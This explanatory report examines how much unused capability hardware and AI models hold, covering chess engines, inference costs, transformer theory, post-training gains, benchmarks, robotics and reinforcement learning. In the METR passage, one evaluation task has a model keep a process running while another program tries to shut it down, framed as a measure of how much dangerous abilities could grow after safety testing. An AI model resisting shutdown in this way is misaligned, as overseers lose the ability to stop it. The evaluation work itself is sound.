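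Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, played slowed-down versions of itself and several older programs. To imitate a slower computer, Hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine in each game. Hippke then used old benchmark results to match each limit to a processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and to the year when such processors went on sale.

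At 2019 speeds, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. At 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), its rating dropped to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, available in desktop computers in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. That difference means little, since Hippke put the error in the speed estimates at perhaps 20%. It is safer to say that Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a good desktop computer of 1997. The follow-up article *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) estimates that it would have reached about 3,000 on such a machine. A player with that rating would be expected to score about 70% against Kasparov.

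Hippke's test allowed Stockfish a gigabyte of memory. A 486 could in principle use that much, but Hippke conceded in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* that it was almost unheard of in 1994. The claim that ordinary hardware was sufficient therefore holds only if Stockfish can play nearly as well with far less memory.

The computers of 1994 could run a chess program like Stockfish 8, but they probably could not have produced it. Stockfish's developers improve it by testing changes over millions of games on volunteers' computers. A claim in 1994 that the 486 had the hardware needed to beat the world champion would have been roughly right, but Stockfish 8 did not come out until 2016, 22 years later.

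Stockfish's advantage over the programs of the day shrank when Hippke went back to the very slow 386 processors of the 1980s, and Hippke expects future chess programs to gain less than a factor of 1,000 in computing power. Chess is also an unusually favourable case because, unlike most human work, it has simple and complete rules, and a programmer can easily tell whether a change made the program stronger.

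### How much of AI's falling cost is due to software

In AI more generally, falling prices give a rough measure of how much more performance better software can get from the same chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

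Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up, so some of the fall reflects shrinking profit margins, which are unrelated to what the hardware can do.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, separated these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They compared how fast prices fell for all models and for open-weight models, which leave little room for a large profit margin because any company can host them. The difference between the two rates is an estimate of the effect of competition. They then divided the open-weight rate by the improvement in chips, whose cost for a fixed performance falls about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to software.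 The last three factors in the table multiply to give the total.

| Test | Total yearly fall in cost | From competition | From chips | From software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, software accounts for 70% of the fall in science and chips for 21%. In mathematics, software accounts for just under half and chips for 15%. Roodman and Bye do not break down the 13-fold fall in their article, but if chips improved at the same rate, they would explain about a seventh of it.

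"Software" here covers everything except chips and competition, including better training data and the distillation of large models into smaller ones. The threefold estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. It comes from models that offered a better combination of price and score than any before them, and when Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the software gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared. Chips may also account for more of the gain, because new ones improve in more than arithmetic per dollar. NVIDIA says its Rubin racks run one large open-weight model at a tenth of the previous generation's cost, though that is the manufacturer's figure for a use that suits the product.

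How fast prices fall depends heavily on what one counts. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices for the quality of the models and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because the number of tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure use) that reasoning models used grew faster than the price of each token fell.

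In all three studies, a given level of quality gets cheaper over time, and software probably explains much of the drop. This supports the idea that existing chips can do far more than they do at first. However, the studies track only abilities that some model already had. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year over the same period, so developers reached each new level by spending more and then lowered the cost. If human-level AI follows that pattern, today's chips may well be enough to run it, but only after someone has built it on a larger system.

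### What a transformer can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the words at once, which makes training fast but limits the model to a fixed number of sequential steps before it answers, however long the question is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

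Suppose five cups are swapped many times, and the task is to work out their final order from the list of swaps. Almost all computer scientists who study the circuit class TC⁰ believe this problem lies outside it, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, no transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve the problem for lists of every length.

The result changes if the model may write down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It can note the order of the cups after each swap, read its own note, and apply the next swap. Every word it writes sends it through all its layers again, so it gets as many consecutive steps as it has room to write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

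- With about log n written steps, the model can do only slightly more than before.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups.
- With a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most of what people use computers for.

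The proofs assume a small change to how standard transformers rescale numbers between layers, and slightly more precise arithmetic as inputs get longer. Under these assumptions, if a computer could do in polynomial time what a human mind does, then some transformer that writes out its steps could do it too. This answers the strongest objection to the transformer, that it is the wrong kind of machine for reasoning.

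The limit on immediate answers is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies only when inputs can be arbitrarily long. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can solve problems of this kind if its depth grows only as the logarithm of the input length. A network with a hundred layers might therefore be able to handle any list of swaps it meets in practice, if it learned this method in training.

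A different design would also have such limits. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) compares three options on problems made of nested parts, such as logical formulas. As the problems grow, a plain transformer needs more layers, a recurrent network (which reads its input one item at a time) needs more memory, and a transformer with a chain of thought needs to write more steps.

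### Why training may not find the solution

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Suppose somebody secretly picks some positions in a string of 100 bits, and the task is to say whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A small network can do this if its designer knows the positions. But training works by small corrections that each have to make the answers slightly better. A guess that is wrong about just one position gives the right answer exactly half the time, no better than a guess that is wrong about all of them. Training therefore gets almost no information about which of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of positions is the right one.

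The difficulty comes from the training method, because a little algebra can recover the secret positions from slightly more than 100 examples. It also largely goes away if the training examples show whether the running count is odd or even after each position, because each step is then simple enough to learn by itself. Written steps can therefore help a transformer both by extending what it can compute and by breaking a task into pieces it can learn in training.

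*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a small transformer to track changing states, as in the cups problem, and that what it learns can carry over to longer lists than it trained on. This is encouraging for the transformer, but the tasks are artificial and the training examples include the correct steps. Nobody can write out the correct steps for running a company or making a scientific discovery, so developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many chains of thought and training strengthens those that led to a good result. There is no proof of how far this method can go.

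### The dispute over what is missing

Theory doesn't settle the question, so the argument is mostly about how to interpret the progress so far. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still believed in what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, computing power, plenty of good data and a training goal that keeps working at scale matter much more than clever new methods.

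Progress since 2024 supports this view. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI also notes that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute, largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well.

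Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start his own company, said in March 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). He thinks that AI needs a world model, which predicts the results of the AI's actions, and that text is too poor a source to learn one from. He has also argued that errors pile up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of going wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1 in 20,000 for 10,000.

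LeCun's formula holds only if the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back, and longer outputs have improved their results, while the formula predicts that longer outputs make results worse. His point about the physical world is more plausible, and high scores on written tests are only weak evidence against it.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in hours, whereas a model needs vast numbers of examples and may still fail on a slightly different task. Sutskever wrote afterwards that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important will continue to be missing", so a rising index is consistent with his view.

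A result from November 2026 supports Sutskever, who described a gap between models' exam results and their usefulness on the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although those two lead its capabilities index. The test covers one small employer with its own idea of good work.

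Patel thinks the main obstacle is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that language models "don't get better over time the way a human would". He compared correcting them through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Amodei responds that training on enough varied tasks, combined with the ability to take in very long inputs, may make continual learning unnecessary.

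The evidence so far supports Patel. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with practice, and reported that the systems struggled to learn from experience. A single game is a narrow test, and stronger models have come out since, but the benchmark measures the disputed ability more directly than an exam does.

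None of these three critics objects mainly to the transformer. LeCun objects to what models learn to predict, Sutskever to how well they generalise, and Patel to the fact that their weights stop changing. LeCun's own experimental world models at Meta were built from transformers, and a transformer that kept updating its weights on the job would still be a transformer. The critics could therefore be right that a new idea is missing, and the transformer design could still be enough.

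The meaning of "transformer" may also shift. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which in three quarters of its layers replaces the transformer's standard attention mechanism with one that needs less computation. If a model like that reached human level, the two sides could disagree about whether it was still a transformer. Today's models might also help invent whatever replaces them. Epoch AI judged in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research, but if it eventually does, transformers could lead to human-level AI without being sufficient for it.

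Learning on the job would be a fair test, because the two sides expect different results. Suppose a model with fixed weights spends six months in an unfamiliar job and can retain what it learns only through its notes and tools. If it improves as much as a capable new employee, Patel is wrong about continual learning, and if it needs no more practice than the employee did, Sutskever is probably wrong about generalisation. LeCun's position would be hard to maintain if a language model with no separate world model could do housework in homes it had never seen. If several more generations of models set records on exams but still played their fiftieth game of something like EBR-bench no better than their first, that would be evidence against the view that scaling and reinforcement learning are enough.

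## How much more the same model can do after further work

Developers can make a finished model much more capable without repeating its main training. The size of the improvement depends on how much work has already gone into the model and on whether anyone can check its answers. The clearest measurements keep the base model fixed and change one thing at a time. Such measurements are scarce, partly because companies often don't reveal whether two of their models share a base.

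### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

In March 2024 METR measured how much GPT-4 had improved since its main training, and how much further METR could improve it. METR wanted to estimate roughly how much a model's dangerous abilities might grow after a safety test.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups. Some asked the model to write programs, repair a faulty server or keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. Others were difficult questions that it could research on the web, or estimates that it had to make without internet access. Questions and reasoning puzzles made up 61% of the total score. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents, which are models inside scaffolding that lets them act repeatedly. It built four scaffolds:

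- The basic version let the model run commands and Python programs.
- The "chat" version used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" version added web browsing, file editing, vision and aids to structured reasoning.
- In the last version, the model also proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

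GPT-4's base model succeeded on 5 ± 2% of the tasks with the basic scaffold. The June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training, scored 30 ± 6% with the same scaffold and 38 ± 6% with METR's most elaborate one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The increase from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant, so METR's work may have added nothing.

OpenAI's post-training had improved the results about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. AutoGPT and another agent built on open-source software did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. Agents had also stopped benefiting from more inference compute by the time they reached METR's limit of 500,000 tokens per task, which METR thought was at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

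METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR still expected considerable room for improvement, and gave reasons why its figures could be too high or too low.

METR may have overestimated the gains because it looked for tasks of medium difficulty, where differences between agents show up most. It kept some groups of tasks only after an agent using GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would have raised the 5% and reduced the apparent effect of post-training.

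METR's estimates of the gains from post-training could be too low because few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 less on those abilities, which may have left more room for easy gains. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training on examples but not by reward. It didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR had also developed its methods mainly on GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have scored below its best. If so, the true gap between the two models was smaller, and post-training was worth more relative to that gap.

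### Compute-equivalent gain

METR compared the effect of post-training with the step from one model to the next because percentage points on different tests don't mean the same thing. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this kind of comparison into a unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

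1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model of the same family would reach p* unaided.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is a 2021 method for solving school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, and a copy of it, called a verifier, learned to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. With the verifier, the small model beat the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3, which had been fine-tuned on the same problems but had no verifier.

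All versions of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their number of weights. The large model used about 26 times as much training compute as the small one. Since the small model did better, the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the verifier took about 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the number used in the original training.

But the method uses far more compute per answer, because writing 100 solutions and rating them takes about 200 times as much inference compute as writing one. The small model needs only 1/26 as much compute to run as the large one, so with the verifier it uses nearly eight times as much per question as the large model. By the usual approximations, this extra compute would use up the saving in training after some 600 million questions. Someone who wants a few hundred answers would keep almost all of the saving,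 but a company serving the general public would do better to train the larger model.

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for more than a dozen techniques.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
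| Prompting for a chain of thought | About 9 on some mathematics and common-sense tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

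The largest numbers are the least trustworthy. If extra training compute hardly improves performance on a task, any technique that does improve it will seem equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. One calculation for the scientific papers, combined with voting among answers, gave 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these results were implausible. They took their data from papers by other researchers, who may have picked tests that favored their own methods. The unit is also meaningless for tasks that no bare model can do at all, which include much of what people build agents for.

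The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each additional technique adds less on the same task, though they had too little data to be sure. Developers now build tool use, instruction following and chains of thought into their models before release, so a user who applies these techniques again will gain much less than the table suggests. That may be why METR's further work improved GPT-4 so little after OpenAI had already trained it.

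### Reasoning training and larger inference budgets

A much larger gain came soon afterwards from reinforcement learning, which METR had been unable to use on GPT-4. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported the results of applying it to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, rewarding the model for correct final answers without first showing it worked examples. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the trained model answered each problem 64 times and DeepSeek scored only the most common answer, the rate reached 86.7%.

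Only the first of these steps changed the weights, while the second used more inference compute. Their effects are hard to separate completely because the training also taught the model to write much longer answers, which use more inference compute. The training may have created the ability or brought out something already in the base model, but either way the base model was enough to start from for a developer with DeepSeek's budget.

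METR's conclusion still holds for the modest effort it tested. A few weeks of work on prompts and tools may add little to a well-trained model, while a large reinforcement-learning run can change it greatly. An outside team's failure to improve a model is therefore a risky guide to what the developer could do with it.

More inference compute helps most when choosing among many attempts takes little compute. AlphaCode, a programming system that DeepMind published in 2022, could discard most of its attempts by running them on the sample tests in each problem. A version with 300 million weights and a million attempts beat one with 9 billion weights and a thousand attempts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making a thousand times as many attempts gave a compute-equivalent gain of over 100.

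Letting a model think for longer before acting can produce a much smaller gain. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models steer a four-legged robot through 11 navigation tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 49 out of 100 with a budget of 20,000 thinking tokens, and 54 when it could choose how long to think at its highest setting. The models tended to fail when they had to track their position or remember a place's layout, which longer reasoning in words may not fix.

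### The claim that benchmarks miss 82% of performance

Repeated attempts are also the basis for the claim, in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, June 2026), that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The researchers gave 21 models ten attempts at every question in 16 benchmarks, covering programming, reasoning, medicine and other subjects, and calculated how well someone could do by choosing the best model or answer each time.

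Suppose that one model can answer every physics question in a test and no chemistry question, and another model can do the reverse. If the test is half physics and half chemistry, each scores 50%, but a person who sends every question to the right model scores 100%. Fowler and colleagues calculate this with an oracle, an imaginary chooser that knows each model's chance of success on each question. If μ(n, l) is the chance that model l answers question n correctly, then:

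best single model = the highest, over all models l, of the average of μ(n, l) over the questions;

oracle = the average, over the questions n, of the highest μ(n, l) among the models.

The oracle's score can never be lower than the best single model's. Across the 16 benchmarks, the best single models averaged 82.4% and the oracle averaged 88.8%. On an average benchmark, the oracle removed 54% of the best model's errors. Fowler and colleagues corrected for luck here, since a model that answered a question correctly ten times out of ten may not do so well in the next ten.

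The 82% figure requires a more powerful oracle. All 21 models answer every question ten times, and a judge that costs nothing and never makes a mistake picks a correct answer if any of the 210 is correct. Average accuracy then rises to 95.2% and errors fall by 82%, but the best single models already had 87% of the oracle's accuracy. The abstract mentions a comparison "at matched cost", but in the paper's results the oracle costs an average of $9.34 per question, about 55 times the 17 cents for the best single models.

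On multiple-choice tests, a perfect judge can raise scores by giving credit for lucky guesses. GPQA Diamond, the science test, has four options per question. If 21 people who knew no science guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and a perfect judge would give the group credit. The judged oracle scored 100% on this test even with one attempt per model, which is hardly evidence of the models' knowledge of science. The weaker oracle, which chooses only the model, benefits less from lucky guesses but still raised the score from 94% to 99%.

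*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined the same issue with 67 models. Choosing among models' answers can't produce a correct answer to a question that every model gets wrong, so such questions limit the accuracy this method can reach. When Chen asked the GPQA Diamond questions without answer options, there were again some that every model got wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single model unless there was a strong indication of which model suited each question.

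The oracle relies on knowing the answers, so no one could add it to a real system. But people can get closer to it in programming, where they can test an answer by running the code. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the best model scored 35.8%. One attempt by each model, with a perfect judge, raised this to 66.7%, and ten attempts each raised it to 77.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the same steps raised the score from 40.8% to 57.4% and then 74.2%, at $123 per task instead of $2.61. Outside a benchmark, though, users have to write their own tests, which will miss some errors.

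For users who can't check the answers, a model's inconsistency matters more than the best of its 210 attempts. Fowler and colleagues rated each model's consistency on a scale from 0%, where its results on a given question are as random as coin tosses, to 100%, where it always gets the same result, right or wrong. The average was 83%. At that level, a model that usually gets a question right will get it wrong about one time in twelve.

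### OpenAI's claim that people underuse its models

OpenAI made a different claim about unused ability in January 2026. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later the company published a report on the subject, and Osborne (2026) gives its main figures in *How countries can end the capability overhang*. A typical "power user" uses about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of these capabilities per person as others.

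These figures measure how people use the models, not what the models can do. The sevenfold difference may mean that typical users are missing out, that they have fewer problems that need long reasoning, or that they tried the advanced features and found them unreliable. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how well the models do work that typical users now do without AI. Epoch AI's November test on its own staff's tasks was a small step in that direction. None of the six models met its standard for an employee, which suggests that some of the reluctance is justified.

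Income alone does not seem to explain the differences in use between countries. Osborne notes that Vietnam and Pakistan are among the heaviest users of tools that let models carry out multi-step work. This supports OpenAI's view that other countries could use the models more than they do. But OpenAI sells these tools, and Osborne runs the programme that offers them to governments, so the company is likely to see low use as an adoption problem.

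In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo put some of the responsibility on the company's own products, writing that "raw intelligence won't be enough" and that OpenAI had to make its models more useful. If awkward products are the main obstacle, better design could let people do much more with existing models at little cost. It won't help much with tasks where one wrong answer in twelve is too many, because those need a more reliable model or an easy way to check its answers.

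### Language models steering a humanoid robot

Robotics offers a clearer example of an ability already in a released model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it emphasised the model's skill with computers and showed its 3D designs. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five rounds, the result was astonishingly good, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

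Researchers at Stanford and Caltech then used Astra to control a humanoid robot. Their system, described in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), stores what the robot has seen and lets the model call on ready-made skills such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. With this scaffolding, Astra directed a real Unitree G1 as it tidied a kitchen that was new to it, without further training for that kitchen.

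Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test from November. The benchmarking firm gave nine language models control of a simulated G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and set them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

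| Model | Full successes in 100 episodes | Score with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The models' ability varied greatly by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The claim that these models can "control a humanoid" is therefore true only of some household tasks, and most people would consider some of the tasks they fail just as easy.

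Tests that Berman and colleagues published in July suggest that earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, had only part of this ability. None of the models tested could make the same type of humanoid stand up from the floor, or control it without a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that turns simple commands into coordinated movements. Balancing in real time would have required about 83 decisions a second, and the models could make fewer than one. With a fixed robot arm, which doesn't need to balance, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it controlled the movements directly.

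Models that could use a pretrained walking controller did much better at steering a four-legged robot, so the ability to direct a robot around a room probably existed before September. The ability to do fine work with the hands seems to be newer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best system across robot benchmarks and finds no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold. General language models now hold the top two places in the overall ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots.

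The sudden rise might partly reflect people trying general models on robots for the first time, and the results depend greatly on how they connect the model to the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. When Astra chose from written descriptions of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier of two tests. When it guided the movements from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder one. Testing only the first method would have badly underestimated the model. The better method cost about $5 per attempt and needed adjustments for the model's slow responses, which limits its use outside a laboratory.

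In two of the simpler control tasks that Berman and colleagues set, most newer models did no better than older ones on the first try but improved much more on later attempts. Five practice rounds may therefore have brought out abilities that a single attempt would have missed, and may have helped the newest models most.

Even so, better connections and more practice are unlikely to account for the whole rise. The robotics company XDOF ran GPT-6 Astra and its successor through the same 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Whether GPT-6 Astra was already sufficient for this depends, as with AI self-improvement, on whether OpenAI built the later model from its weights. Someone could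 test how much the models of 2025 could have done by running Artificial Analysis' simulation on those still available, with the same tools and the same five rounds of practice.

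## Whether post-training reveals abilities or creates them

Three students fail the same algebra exam. The first wasn't trying and could have passed that day. The second knows all the methods but couldn't see how to combine them, and solves the problems after a one-line hint. The third has never studied algebra. Most people would say that the first student already had the ability and the third did not. Whether the second had it depends on how much help one allows. If one allows enough, even the third student counts as having the ability, since a year of lessons would probably be enough to pass.

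Post-training can make a model much better at a task, as reinforcement learning did for DeepSeek's base model in competition mathematics. Researchers disagree in a similar way about whether such training reveals abilities or creates them. A tester could let a base model try each task many times to find out what it might become. This would work if training can only reveal abilities, but it would miss some of the abilities a developer could later add if training can create them.

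### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can verify, such as calculations with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common version, called GRPO, compares each reward with the average for all attempts at that problem. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.125, so the right attempts are 0.875 above it and the wrong ones 0.125 below. Training adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

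If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer. When the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 does, so a whole training run could pass without a reward.

To find out whether a model can ever solve a problem, researchers let it try many times and calculate pass@k. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

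pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, because the chance of failing every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The ranking of two models by average pass@k on a benchmark can reverse as k increases. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on every problem, and training raises this to 90% on six problems in ten but lowers it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 54% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 99%.

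### The case that training only reveals

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

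In one of the paper's own training runs, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. The choice among six training algorithms made little difference. With each of them, the trained model's score on one attempt stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256.

The trained models' solutions do not seem to have been new either. With enough attempts, the base model could solve almost every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

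Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that a teacher can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

Their evidence is strong for the training runs they examined, but those runs were small by the standards of leading developers. The evidence leaves open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base model. Epoch AI has observed that later models gained some abilities that no amount of inference compute had given earlier ones, which suggests that more training might.

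### The case that training creates

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that the choice of problems explained the result. If a base model can solve nearly everything in a benchmark given enough attempts, further training has little to add. They therefore built a task that the model could not have been trained on. It used 25 functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", that change a string of letters, for instance by removing adjacent duplicates.

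They first taught Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to apply each function by itself. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying two functions in a row, showing the model only the functions' names. They trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of others. They compared this with reinforcement learning on single functions and with a simpler method in which the model learns to imitate its own correct answers.

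| Training after learning the functions | Score on two functions | Score on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct answers on two functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs of functions raised the score on problems with four functions from 1% to 15%. On problems with one or two functions, the untrained model caught up given more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, the gap between the models widened with more attempts. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

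This training also changed the kind of mistakes the model made. Before it, over half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one of the functions. Afterward, none did, and most of the remaining failures were slips in applying a single function. The learning also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle on which the model had no reinforcement learning, and its score at one level of difficulty rose from 17% to 35%. For this to happen, the model first needed to know the puzzle's basic operations.

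This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it could not otherwise solve in any practical number of attempts. However, the model could already solve many of the two-function problems given enough tries, so the training had some right answers to reward. The new ability developed from one that the model already showed occasionally.

Reinforcement learning is much less effective at teaching a model to combine skills when the model has learned them only separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small algebra problems produced no improvement in a model that had learned only the separate parts. After the model had seen examples with two parts, the same kind of training helped substantially. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. The model's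 success rate stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Training on worked combinations first brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

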